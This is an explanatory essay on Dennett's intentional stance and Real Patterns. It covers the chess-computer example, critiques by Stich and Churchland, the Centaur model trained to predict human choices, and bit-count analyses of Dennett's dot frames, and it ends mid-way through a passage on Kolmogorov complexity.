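# The intentional stance and real patterns: when beliefs and goals are a good way to predict a system

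## Background: three ways to predict what a system will do

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. This means working out what a person, animal or machine ought to believe and want in its situation, then expecting it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy and built a theory of belief on it. He called a system an intentional system if the strategy predicts its behavior reliably and extensively. According to his theory, any such system has beliefs and desires in the full sense, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

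Dennett developed the theory over twenty years. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the strategy, with a chess-playing computer as the main example, and claimed only that the strategy works. *True Believers* (1981) made the stronger claim that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) collected essays on the subject. *Real Patterns* (1991) argued that beliefs are real because they belong to real patterns in behavior. Roughly, data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item.

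Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, not if it is on purpose. This usage goes back to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. A belief may be about the weather and a desire about dinner, while a stone is not about anything. Brentano thought this feature separated the mental from the physical. In 1971, Dennett preferred a test based on language, in which talk is intentional if swapping two names for the same thing can make a true statement false. For example, someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, even though Twain was Clemens.

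Folk psychology is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of interpreting one another as believing, wanting and intending things. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so you predict that he will not go. You can do this without knowing anything about Jay's brain. Folk psychology also helps people sympathize with others and organize their memories, but Dennett considered its predictive power central to all these uses. The intentional stance is the same practice stated as a method, and it can be applied to anything it works on.

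### One chess computer, three stances

Suppose you are playing against a chess computer and want to predict its next move. You could take the physical stance, which means starting from the machine's physical state and applying the laws of nature. The computers of 1971 printed their moves, so you would have to calculate everything from the energy of your keystroke, through the circuitry, to the type striking the paper. Dennett thought this would work in principle. Even quantum effects should cancel out in a digital machine, unless somebody had built in a randomizer that ran on radium. In practice, there are too many variables to calculate. The physical stance is the only one from which you can predict a malfunction, and it is useful mainly when something has gone wrong and a single obvious fact is enough to predict the result. For example, the computer will not answer if it is unplugged or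 full of flood water.

The design stance requires the program instead. You assume that the machine works as its makers designed it to, and follow the program's instructions yourself to arrive at the move. You need to know what each part is for, but not what it is made of. You can also choose how finely to divide the machine, whether into strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors and switches. At every level you are assuming that each part does its job, so a burnt-out component can make the prediction wrong without warning. A program can also be too complex to predict this way, and by Dennett's account the best chess programs of 1971 already were, even for their own designers.

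The third way is the intentional stance, in which you ignore the circuits and the program and work out what the best move would be. You need to know the rules of chess, the position on the board, the computer's goals (checkmate above all, then winning pieces and defending its own) and the information it has. You then assume that the machine works as designed and that its design is good, so it will find the best move or one close to it.

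The intentional stance often yields a short list of moves rather than a single one. In a typical position a player has many legal moves, but Dennett estimated that only about half a dozen have anything to recommend them. He later said the stance can usually eliminate ninety percent of legal moves. When one move is clearly the least bad, the prediction narrows to that move.

Dennett called predictions from the intentional stance "very precarious", and they can fail in more ways than predictions from the other two stances. They fail if the computer breaks down, as design-stance predictions do, and also if the program is badly written and does not play the best move. You may misjudge what information the computer has, which might include your weakness for trading knights against bishops or your inability to see four moves ahead. The position may have no single best move, or you may be the weaker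 player and fail to find the move that the computer finds. Modern chess programs outplay every human, so this last problem now affects anyone who tries the method without a program of their own.

Which stance to take toward the machine depends on the task, and none of the three is the single correct one. In Dennett's account, an opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. The same person can take all three at different times without contradiction.

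### How an intentional prediction works

In Dennett's method, we first decide to treat the object as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

In one of Dennett's examples, a chess computer could take your knight but would lose a rook in the moves that follow. You assume that the computer is rational. It has a record of every move so far and can look some way ahead, so it ought to believe that taking the knight loses the rook. Its purpose is to win, so it ought to want to keep the rook more than it wants to take the knight. You therefore predict that it won't take the knight.

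The predictor uses a rule to work out what the system ought to believe, without looking inside it. Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. The rule is limited to the system's interests because people don't learn every truth available to them. A person sitting in a room could easily learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but normally doesn't, because the ratio has no bearing on their interests. False beliefs need a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may wrongly believe a rumor because he rightly believes that Jones told it to him and that Jones is no fool. Dennett guessed that the rule would cover more than ninety percent of anyone's beliefs, though he doubted that people could agree on how to count them.

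To attribute desires, the predictor starts with a basic list, which for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Attributing bizarre or self-destructive desires, like attributing false beliefs, requires a separate explanation.

Predicting a system from its beliefs and goals requires assuming that it is rational to some degree. Dennett began by assuming perfect rationality and lowered the estimate as mistakes came in. His 1971 paper illustrates the need for such an assumption with a mouse that sees a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. Everyone expects the mouse to go right, but this assumes that it combines its belief that there is a cat on the left with its belief that it had better not go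 where a cat is. If it never combined them, we could predict nothing from the two beliefs.

Inferring beliefs and desires from actions may seem circular. A man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Any single action fits many pairs of belief and desire. Dennett answers by appealing to the same "ought". He argues that over the long run people have the beliefs and desires that suit their circumstances, because evolution has designed them well enough for that.

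This leaves room to explain away failed predictions. People first suppose that the other person lacked some information (he must not have heard) or had different priorities, and they doubt his rationality only later. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner suspected that talk of beliefs was empty because it could accommodate almost any data. Dennett answered with a bet that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The example shows that intentional predictions can have content when someone makes them in advance, but it doesn't show the same for explanations that people put together afterwards.

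### Which stance overrides which

The stances can lead to different predictions. Suppose a chess program has a bug that makes it throw away its queen in certain endgames. Someone using the intentional stance would predict a sound move, while a programmer who had traced the code would correctly predict the blunder. If a memory chip then failed, the programmer would be wrong too, and only someone who knew about the chip could predict what would happen.

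Dennett's general rule, stated in a footnote, is that physical-stance predictions trump design-stance predictions, which trump intentional-stance predictions. But predictions from the lower stances apply to fewer systems and usually take too much computation to be practical. Tracing one program's code lets you predict only that program, whereas you can expect any competent chess player to protect its queen. Dennett also gave the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

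Besides accuracy, a reason to move down from the intentional stance is to explain a system's intelligence, which an intentional prediction assumes and so cannot explain. Dennett compared this assumption to taking out a loan. A theorist who describes a signal in the brain has assumed that something can read it, and must repay the loan by showing how parts with no understanding do the reading. Dennett therefore thought a science of mind should move from intentional to design explanations, even where folk psychology predicts well.

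The design stance may not belong in the middle of this ordering. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found that Dennett used "design stance" in two ways. Sometimes it means only that a thing has parts with functions. At other times it means that somebody designed the thing for a purpose, as when Dennett explained living things by the reasons of "Mother Nature". On the second reading, the predictor must first take the intentional stance toward the designer, so the design stance assumes more than the intentional stance and no longer sits below it. Vermaas and colleagues proposed recognizing two separate design stances, and they showed from work in engineering, psychology and archaeology that people use both.

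They also recount an older objection by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued that an artifact malfunctions only relative to what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of hearts and kidneys, then biological design depends on someone's intentions, which is not what Dennett wanted from natural selection. If not, organisms and artifacts need different accounts.

This problem matters little for predicting a chess computer. Someone with the code can follow it line by line without considering the programmer's aims, and the resulting prediction should still be trusted over a guess about the best move. The ordering of the stances needs only the weaker reading, on which the design stance considers a system's parts and what they do.

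### What kind of thing a belief is

One can use the intentional stance as a method of prediction while doubting that chess computers believe anything. Dennett left that question open in 1971. He wrote that calling something an intentional system meant only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to explain and predict its behavior, not that it really has them. By 1981 his view had become a form of interpretationism, on which to have beliefs is to be a system that an interpreter can make good sense of by attributing beliefs to it.

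Dennett contrasted two views of belief. On the first, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether he has a certain virus, an internal matter that outsiders can only guess at. On the second, it is like asking whether he has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what the questioner cares about. Drawing on both, Dennett held that belief is objective but can be seen only by someone using the intentional strategy, and can be confirmed only by that strategy's success.

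Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, started from the task of making sense of a speaker whose language is completely unknown. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) combines interpretationism, also called interpretivism, with dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. Curry defends this combination against Krzysztof Poslajko's objection that dispositionalism does better alone.

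Many philosophers instead take beliefs to be inner objects. Jerry Fodor held that a belief is a sentence in a "language of thought" that the brain stores and operates on, much as a computer does with its code. Dennett did not rule this out, but he thought ordinary language makes it look more obvious than it is. People have to put their convictions into definite words, which makes the convictions more precise than they were before.

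At the other extreme is the view that beliefs are useful fictions. Dennett (1988) recalls in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that W. V. Quine accepted that nobody can do without talk of beliefs in daily life, but called it an "essentially dramatic idiom" from which no one could directly build a science. Paul Churchland went further and expected neuroscience to replace folk psychology, as astronomy replaced the celestial spheres. Churchland admired folk psychology's predictive record as much as Fodor did, but they disagreed about what explains it.

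Dennett placed himself in between and compared beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody can find by cutting an object open, but engineers must account for it to build things that stay upright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* makes a similar comparison with the equator. No red stripe marks the equator in the Congo, but it is still true that the country lies on it.

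Dennett reported that critics rejected his comparison of beliefs to centers of gravity for opposite reasons, Peter Smith because centers of gravity are obviously fictions and Fred Dretske because they are obviously real. Dennett's own choice of words had added to the confusion. Stich noted in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett had once called his view "instrumentalism", the usual label for treating beliefs as convenient tools, but later regretted the term as "a tactical error" and said he had been a sort of realist all along. In a 1991 paper Dennett called the position "mild realism", but he ended by declining to say whether it was realism or instrumentalism, since he thought the view was clearer than either label.

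## Why cheap prediction is said to justify attributing beliefs

In *True Believers*, Dennett argued that people have beliefs because of how well their behavior can be predicted by treating them as rational agents. This method predicts much of what people do, and more than any other method anyone can carry out. Whether it would work is a matter of fact, even if nobody chooses to use it. It works because human behavior contains regularities that only a description in terms of beliefs and desires reveals. Dennett held that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in this way, so anything else that can be predicted this way also has beliefs on his view.

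Dennett used astrology to show why it is a matter of fact whether a method of prediction works. As far as anyone knows, horoscopes don't predict anyone's life. If they did predict some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", and this would be an interesting truth about them even if astrologers had no idea why their method worked.

### The lectern and the thermostat

The intentional stance works at least a little on many things that few people would call believers. Dennett described clams as staying shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and apple trees as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but is sometimes tricked into taking the second-best, so you can protect a water pump by offering the lightning a better path that is easier to notice. Given such examples, the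 definition of an intentional system might exclude nothing.

Dennett raised this worry himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answered that this interpretation gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its belief and desire to fit.

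The interpretation looks even worse if a caretaker pushes the lectern into the corridor. An agent that wanted to be at the center of the world would try to get back. The lectern stays in the corridor, so the interpreter has to attribute a new belief to it after the fact. The rule "it stays where people put it" covers both cases without mentioning beliefs.

The thermostat is a harder case, because calling it a believer helps some people predict it, although an engineer can predict it without doing so. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. But he thought even these descriptions were too generous, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Strictly, we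 can say only that it "believes" that something is too much one way or the other, and responds.

Dennett then imagined improving the device. He gave it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gave it more tasks, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but heating a room, and so leaves fewer ways to interpret its states. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, although others remain possible in principle. At that point, Dennett said, the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He thought the change happens by degrees over a very long series of steps, with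 no single point at which real belief begins.

Some of Dennett's sympathizers want a stricter test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a "unity condition", under which attributing beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A dog that wants to get out may scratch at the door, whine, or fetch its lead, and the desire connects these actions. A simple thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so a belief or desire would have nothing to unite. The condition fits Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, and it requires more than that a description be useful to someone who knows no engineering.

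### Martians who predict by physics alone

People need the intentional stance partly because they cannot calculate what a brain will do. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if Martians could. Dennett described these Martians as perfect physicists who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. By following particles, they can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without thinking of brokers or bids. If a system is a believer only for those who need the intentional stance to predict it, then people are believers for each other but not for the Martians. Dennett had admitted that his earlier writing invited this reading, and he wanted to rule it out.

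Dennett answered that the Martians would miss what different physical movements can have in common. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in the same way, and the Martians would not see that each is an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Similarly, Dennett argued, nobody understands an internal combustion engine without realizing that various devices could fill a spark plug's socket and do its job.

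In a second story, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after a Mrs. Gardner answers the phone. She says her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after tracing a huge number of interactions, including the car braking at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also predict the Earthling's words, as physical events. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that someone with so little information could produce a true sentence about the car.

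Dennett pointed out a flaw in the story, which is that a Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as having beliefs and a wish to win. He concluded that the Martians might fail to notice that humans are intentional systems, but could not lack the concept of one, because beings who observe, predict and communicate must see themselves that way.

It is less clear that the Martians would be ignorant of any fact. They could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another phone, or if his colleague had made the call, and they could do this correctly for as many variations as they liked. But they could only say which variations leave the market unaffected by listing them, whereas "He ordered 500 shares" identifies them in four words. A critic can say that this is only a convenient summary of facts the Martians already have, and Dennett has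 to reply that the availability of such a summary is itself a fact about the world.

The Martian argument also changes why saving effort matters. The lectern doesn't count as a believer, because attributing beliefs to it saves the predictor no effort. The Martians don't need a shortcut to predict people, yet Dennett still counts people as believers. So the saved effort is evidence of a pattern that would exist even if nobody needed a shortcut, and it can't be what makes people believers.

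### When people do not do what they ought to do

An interpreter using the intentional stance predicts that people will do what they ought to do, given their beliefs and desires. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, objected that people are often irrational and that we have no trouble describing them that way in everyday psychology. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives you two cents too little in change, everyone assumes that he is not very good at sums yet. An interpreter who insists that he is rational must instead assume that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he wants to cheat you.

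Another of Stich's examples is an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Someone else knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but buys a bar and eats it anyway. An ideally rational agent would do neither. Stich concluded that if we replaced the ordinary idea of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe our own mistakes or how we learn to avoid them. Psychologists' own terms would rule out the errors in reasoning that they study.

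Dennett put off discussing irrationality in *True Believers*, but Stich found two replies to the problem elsewhere in his work. One, which Stich called the hard line, is that intentional description no longer works when a system stops being rational, so the predictor must move to the design stance, as people sometimes do with the insane. Natural selection is supposed to keep such cases rare by favoring creatures with true beliefs and good habits of reasoning.

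Stich answered that selection favors whatever is useful. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs but a good chance of surviving. Dennett sometimes seemed to use "rational" to mean whatever selection favors. But then you would have to study an animal's body, history and environment to work out what it ought to believe. The stance would lose its main advantage, which is that you can use it without knowing such things.

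According to the soft line, people start by assuming perfect rationality, then correct their predictions using what they have learned about human failings. Dennett at first compared this to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. By 1981 he accepted that people learn such corrections from experience, but insisted that the corrections rest on a framework of what is rational.

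Stich preferred this reply but thought it didn't need the ideal of perfect rationality, because we judge other people by comparison with ourselves. He imagined a safety worker called Otto, who has instructions to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, remembers the instructions and does nothing, and later says that it never occurred to him. Nobody would accept this excuse, because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves. But we readily understand and forgive an engineer who missed a logical consequence of his data that nobody could have drawn until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, even though he also fell short of perfect rationality.

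The soft line is enough to defend the claim that people are intentional systems. You can predict that the boy will take your money, pour the lemonade and hand back roughly the right coins. He gets only the exact change wrong, and Dennett's test requires only reliable prediction. Dennett also conceded that where people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

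But this reply has a weakness, because many human errors are systematic, and someone who knows the usual mistakes will predict people better than someone who knows only what would be rational. Dennett thought that rigorous predictions of such mistakes would belong to the design stance. He gave the example of predicting that a chess player will forget about your knight once you move your queen. Yet this prediction still depends on what the player knows, wants and overlooks. Stich's objection therefore counts more against Dennett's rule for working out beliefs and desires than against the idea that beliefs and desires predict behavior.

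### Churchland's forecast and Dennett's wager

Dennett thought nobody could seriously doubt that the intentional stance predicts behavior well. He asked readers to imagine the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Anyone can predict much of what would follow, even though nobody could have predicted the announcement itself. The president would meet the cabinet and suspend the secretary, officials would hold a news conference, and newspapers would print editorials and then letters about the editorials. No usable extension of physics or biology could predict that sequence. The stance is worse at predicting details, such as exactly which shares a trader will buy or the exact words of a politician's speech.

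These examples are persuasive, but Dennett chose them himself and kept no count of failures. His best supporting evidence is a comparison with astrology in *Real Patterns*, where he wrote that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, only by selling those patterns to others.

According to Dennett, Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so clearly superior to folk psychology that everyone would switch to it, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agreed that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would predict some of what now looks like noise. But at its most detailed, such a description would list the state of every neuron, and hardly anyone would want to use it, however accurate it was. He admitted that a better general-purpose system than the intentional stance was possible, and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet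 on one.

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thought Dennett was unfair to treat Churchland's view as a hunch. Champagne compared two text messages about what a person is doing. One gives the position and velocity of every particle in the person's body, and the other reports that so-and-so is sitting in a certain room. The second message is much shorter, but nobody could recover the first from it. If you want a complete account of the material world, brevity doesn't justify losing that information.

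Champagne nevertheless sided with Dennett, because no science works by listing everything. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress the planets' positions and leave out many details. If leaving out details discredited beliefs, it would also discredit most of science, including the neuroscience that Churchland hoped for.

The bet has no agreed terms. Dennett counted ease of use as part of a method's value, while an eliminativist of the kind Champagne describes gives it no weight. If a predictor were more accurate than folk psychology but much harder to use, both sides could say they had won. Researchers have since built predictors like this for one kind of behavior, the choices people make in psychology experiments.

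### Networks trained on human choices

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Online participants chose between pairs of gambles, and the dataset, choices13k, covers about 13,000 of these problems. The researchers trained neural networks on the choices and gave some of the networks the form of an existing theory, such as the theory that people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. This led them to a new theory that predicted choices more accurately than the old ones but that people could still understand. In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found signs of bias in the data. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than expected, which suggested that they answered more randomly than people in laboratories do.

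Choices13k later became a small part of a much larger dataset. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out every experiment in plain English, including the instructions, what the participant saw, and which key the participant pressed. They then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to predict the key presses, and called the result Centaur. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

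To test Centaur, the team held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment from training. They scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and averaged the scores. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

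| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for a score of 0.56. This is an improvement, but much of what people do is still unpredicted. The result for logical reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers, and guessing evenly among five would score 1.61.

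Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrated this with a task in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, because people usually do, but when it plays the task itself it never adapts to the switch.

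When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a slot-machine task by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the wrong machine to the end. Llama adapted more as expected, although it had predicted individual choices less well than Centaur. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of task and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree, so whether Centaur appears to act like people depends partly on which features of behavior one checks. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training, a specialized model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did. The slot-machine data came from a simulated learner, and the predictions in the second task covered only six people.

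Namazova and colleagues also noted that the original comparison put the specialized models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person's earlier choices and then use it to predict the same person's later ones, whereas Binz and colleagues tested the models on people whose choices had not been used to fit them.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses information about what participants are trying to do. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks in both conditions. This is only limited evidence that Centaur ignores participants' aims, because the remaining text still included the points each choice had earned, which make the aim easy to guess. Liu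 and Ding then removed everything except the list of keys that the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks, apparently by picking up habits such as repeating or alternating. It did better with the full text in every case, so it was using more than these habits.

Other critics object that prediction alone explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it specifies no mechanisms of thought and could be trained on any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related point about a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was just rewarded. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two strategies without an explicit mechanism for planning. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the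 mind, but they carry less weight against it as a rival to the intentional stance, which also predicts people without describing any mechanism.

### Who has to find the prediction cheap

Centaur supports part of what Churchland expected. Some of the variation in human choices that looks like noise to an ordinary observer is predictable, and a large network can predict it without a built-in assumption that people are rational. But Centaur isn't the replacement he had in mind, because it learned from behavior rather than brains, and its input already describes the world in terms of options, rewards and goals. In that input, pressing the C key with a thumb is the same choice as pressing it with a finger. Centaur therefore relies on the grouping of movements into actions that the Martians were supposed to miss.

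The experiments also don't test most of what folk psychology is good at. Anyone can predict that participants will read the instructions, press one of the permitted keys and generally try to earn points. Centaur's advantage is in predicting which of a few reasonable options a person will pick. Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance narrows down the options, not that it precisely predicts the choice among them.

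One result in the Centaur paper favors Dennett more directly. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. On a measure that rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

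The researchers then examined choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In these, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. Blending the two parts of the rule, instead of applying them in order, brought its score to 71.7. So a short rule about what people take into account predicted their choices as well as the 70-billion-parameter network did, although the researchers needed the network to find it. This was one experiment with fewer than 100 participants, and it doesn't show that such a rule exists for every task.

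Centaur took far more effort to build than it takes to use. Training it required millions of recorded choices and an existing language model that had itself taken far more resources to build. Once trained, it can make a prediction in moments for anyone with the right hardware. Folk psychology also relies on earlier development. Dennett held that evolution and culture had already settled how much accuracy people would trade for speed. Predicting that someone will duck therefore feels effortless, because the ability to do it developed over a very long time before anyone now using it was born.

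This makes ease of prediction an awkward basis for deciding who has beliefs. If prediction must be easy for an unaided human, the test is tied to one species. If it must be easy for whoever is predicting, people could stop having beliefs because the predictor got a better computer, and Dennett had already rejected that kind of result in the Martian case. He needed a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on the predictor's equipment. In *Real Patterns* he tried to base one on the length of a description in bits.

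## What it means for a pattern to compress data

*Real Patterns* centers on how many bits (zeros and ones) you have to send to give someone far away an exact copy of a picture. A regular picture needs fewer bits than an irregular one, no matter who sends it. Dennett used this fact to say when a pattern is real, and he tried the idea on printed dots before applying it to beliefs.

### Six frames of dots

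Dennett wrote a program that printed six small pictures, which he called frames and labeled A to F. Each frame has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In every row the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, producing five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern Dennett named "bar code". The program also added random noise, and he changed only the amount from one frame to the next. Frame D is almost clean. Frames A and C have 25 percent noise, and the squares still show through. Frame F has so much noise that nobody can see the squares.

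The crudest way to transmit a frame is to send its bit map, which gives the color of every dot in order. This takes 900 bits for any frame. Frame D needs fewer, because you can send the instruction for the bar code pattern and then list the dots that break it, such as dots 57 and 88. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

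Dennett based his account of patterns on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Chaitin calls a series random if the smallest algorithm that can specify it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. Dennett added that any series that isn't random in this sense has a pattern. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, credit Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff with reaching Chaitin's idea independently in the 1960s. Suñé and Martínez illustrate it with two lists of a million digits. One records tosses of a fair coin, and it has no description much shorter than the list itself. The other can be fully described as "01" repeated half a million times.

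Dennett required a description to belong to a general system that can describe any frame. This rules out beating the bit map by giving each frame a name and sending only the letter F, because there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and naming them all takes names as long as the bit maps. The same kind of counting shows that patterns are rare. Fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions are shorter than 890 bits, so no system can save more than ten bits on more than about one frame in a thousand. A frame filled in by tossing coins will almost certainly have no significant pattern.

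### What the frames cost in bits

Dennett gave no bit counts for his frames, but we can calculate them if we take noise to mean the share of dots with the wrong color. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. At 1 percent noise, listing the nine wrong dots takes about 88 bits, compared with 900 for the bit map. At 10 percent, the list takes 883 bits, and adding the instruction for bar code eliminates the small remaining saving. At 25 percent, the level of frames A and C, the list is more than twice as long as the bit map.

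Listing wastes bits because a list puts the exceptions in some order, and the order makes no difference to the picture. You could list the same nine dots in 362,880 different orders. A better code treats the exceptions as a set. The sender and receiver agree on a numbering of all the possible sets of nine dots, of which there are about 10²¹, and the sender transmits the number of the right set. For 900 dots, of which a fraction *p* are exceptions, this takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits. H is the binary entropy:

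H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The number of bits per dot needed to record the exceptions is zero when there are none. It reaches its maximum of one when half the dots are exceptions, because the pattern then doesn't help you guess any dot.

| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list them one by one | Bits to send them as a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
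| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

The message must also include the pattern itself. If the receiver already knows what kind of figure to draw, this takes three eight-bit numbers (the number of rows, the dots in a row and the width of a bar), or 24 bits in total. Stating the number of exceptions takes about ten more. Frames A and C then take about 764 bits each, a saving of 15 percent. They pass Dennett's test, though not with the list of exceptions he suggested. The saving is small but very unlikely to be luck, since fewer than one frame in 10³⁹ can be shortened by more than 130 bits.

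Dennett expected the description of frame F to be very slightly longer than its bit map. He was right if you send the exceptions as a set, but listing them one by one would take nearly five times as many bits as the bit map.

Ordinary compression software gives similar results. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each noisier than the last. Each image takes up 65 KB uncompressed, and the compressed files are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. The pattern therefore fades gradually as noise increases, until the software can't make the file any smaller.

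Dennett denied that frame F has a pattern, even though the bar-code program printed it, because he thought a pattern must be something that an observer could in principle recognize. But a short subroutine generated the frame's pseudo-random noise, and Dennett noted in a footnote that anyone with a description of such a subroutine can regenerate the same digits. His program, together with the subroutine and its starting value, would therefore reproduce frame F dot for dot. If all of this fits into fewer than 900 bits, frame F contains a real pattern by his own criterion. For a much larger frame made in the same way, the description would certainly take fewer bits than the frame's bitmap.

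### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A string has a pattern if K(*x*) is clearly smaller than the length of *x*.

This length depends on the programming language. Dennett's phrase "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white" has 51 characters, so at eight bits each it takes 408 bits, which would eliminate the saving on frames A and C. A language with a single-letter command for drawing bar code would need only eight bits. Someone could design a computer that prints one particular random-looking frame at the press of a key.

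Mathematicians therefore choose a reference machine, which is a computer able to run any program, and measure every program on it. For any two such machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

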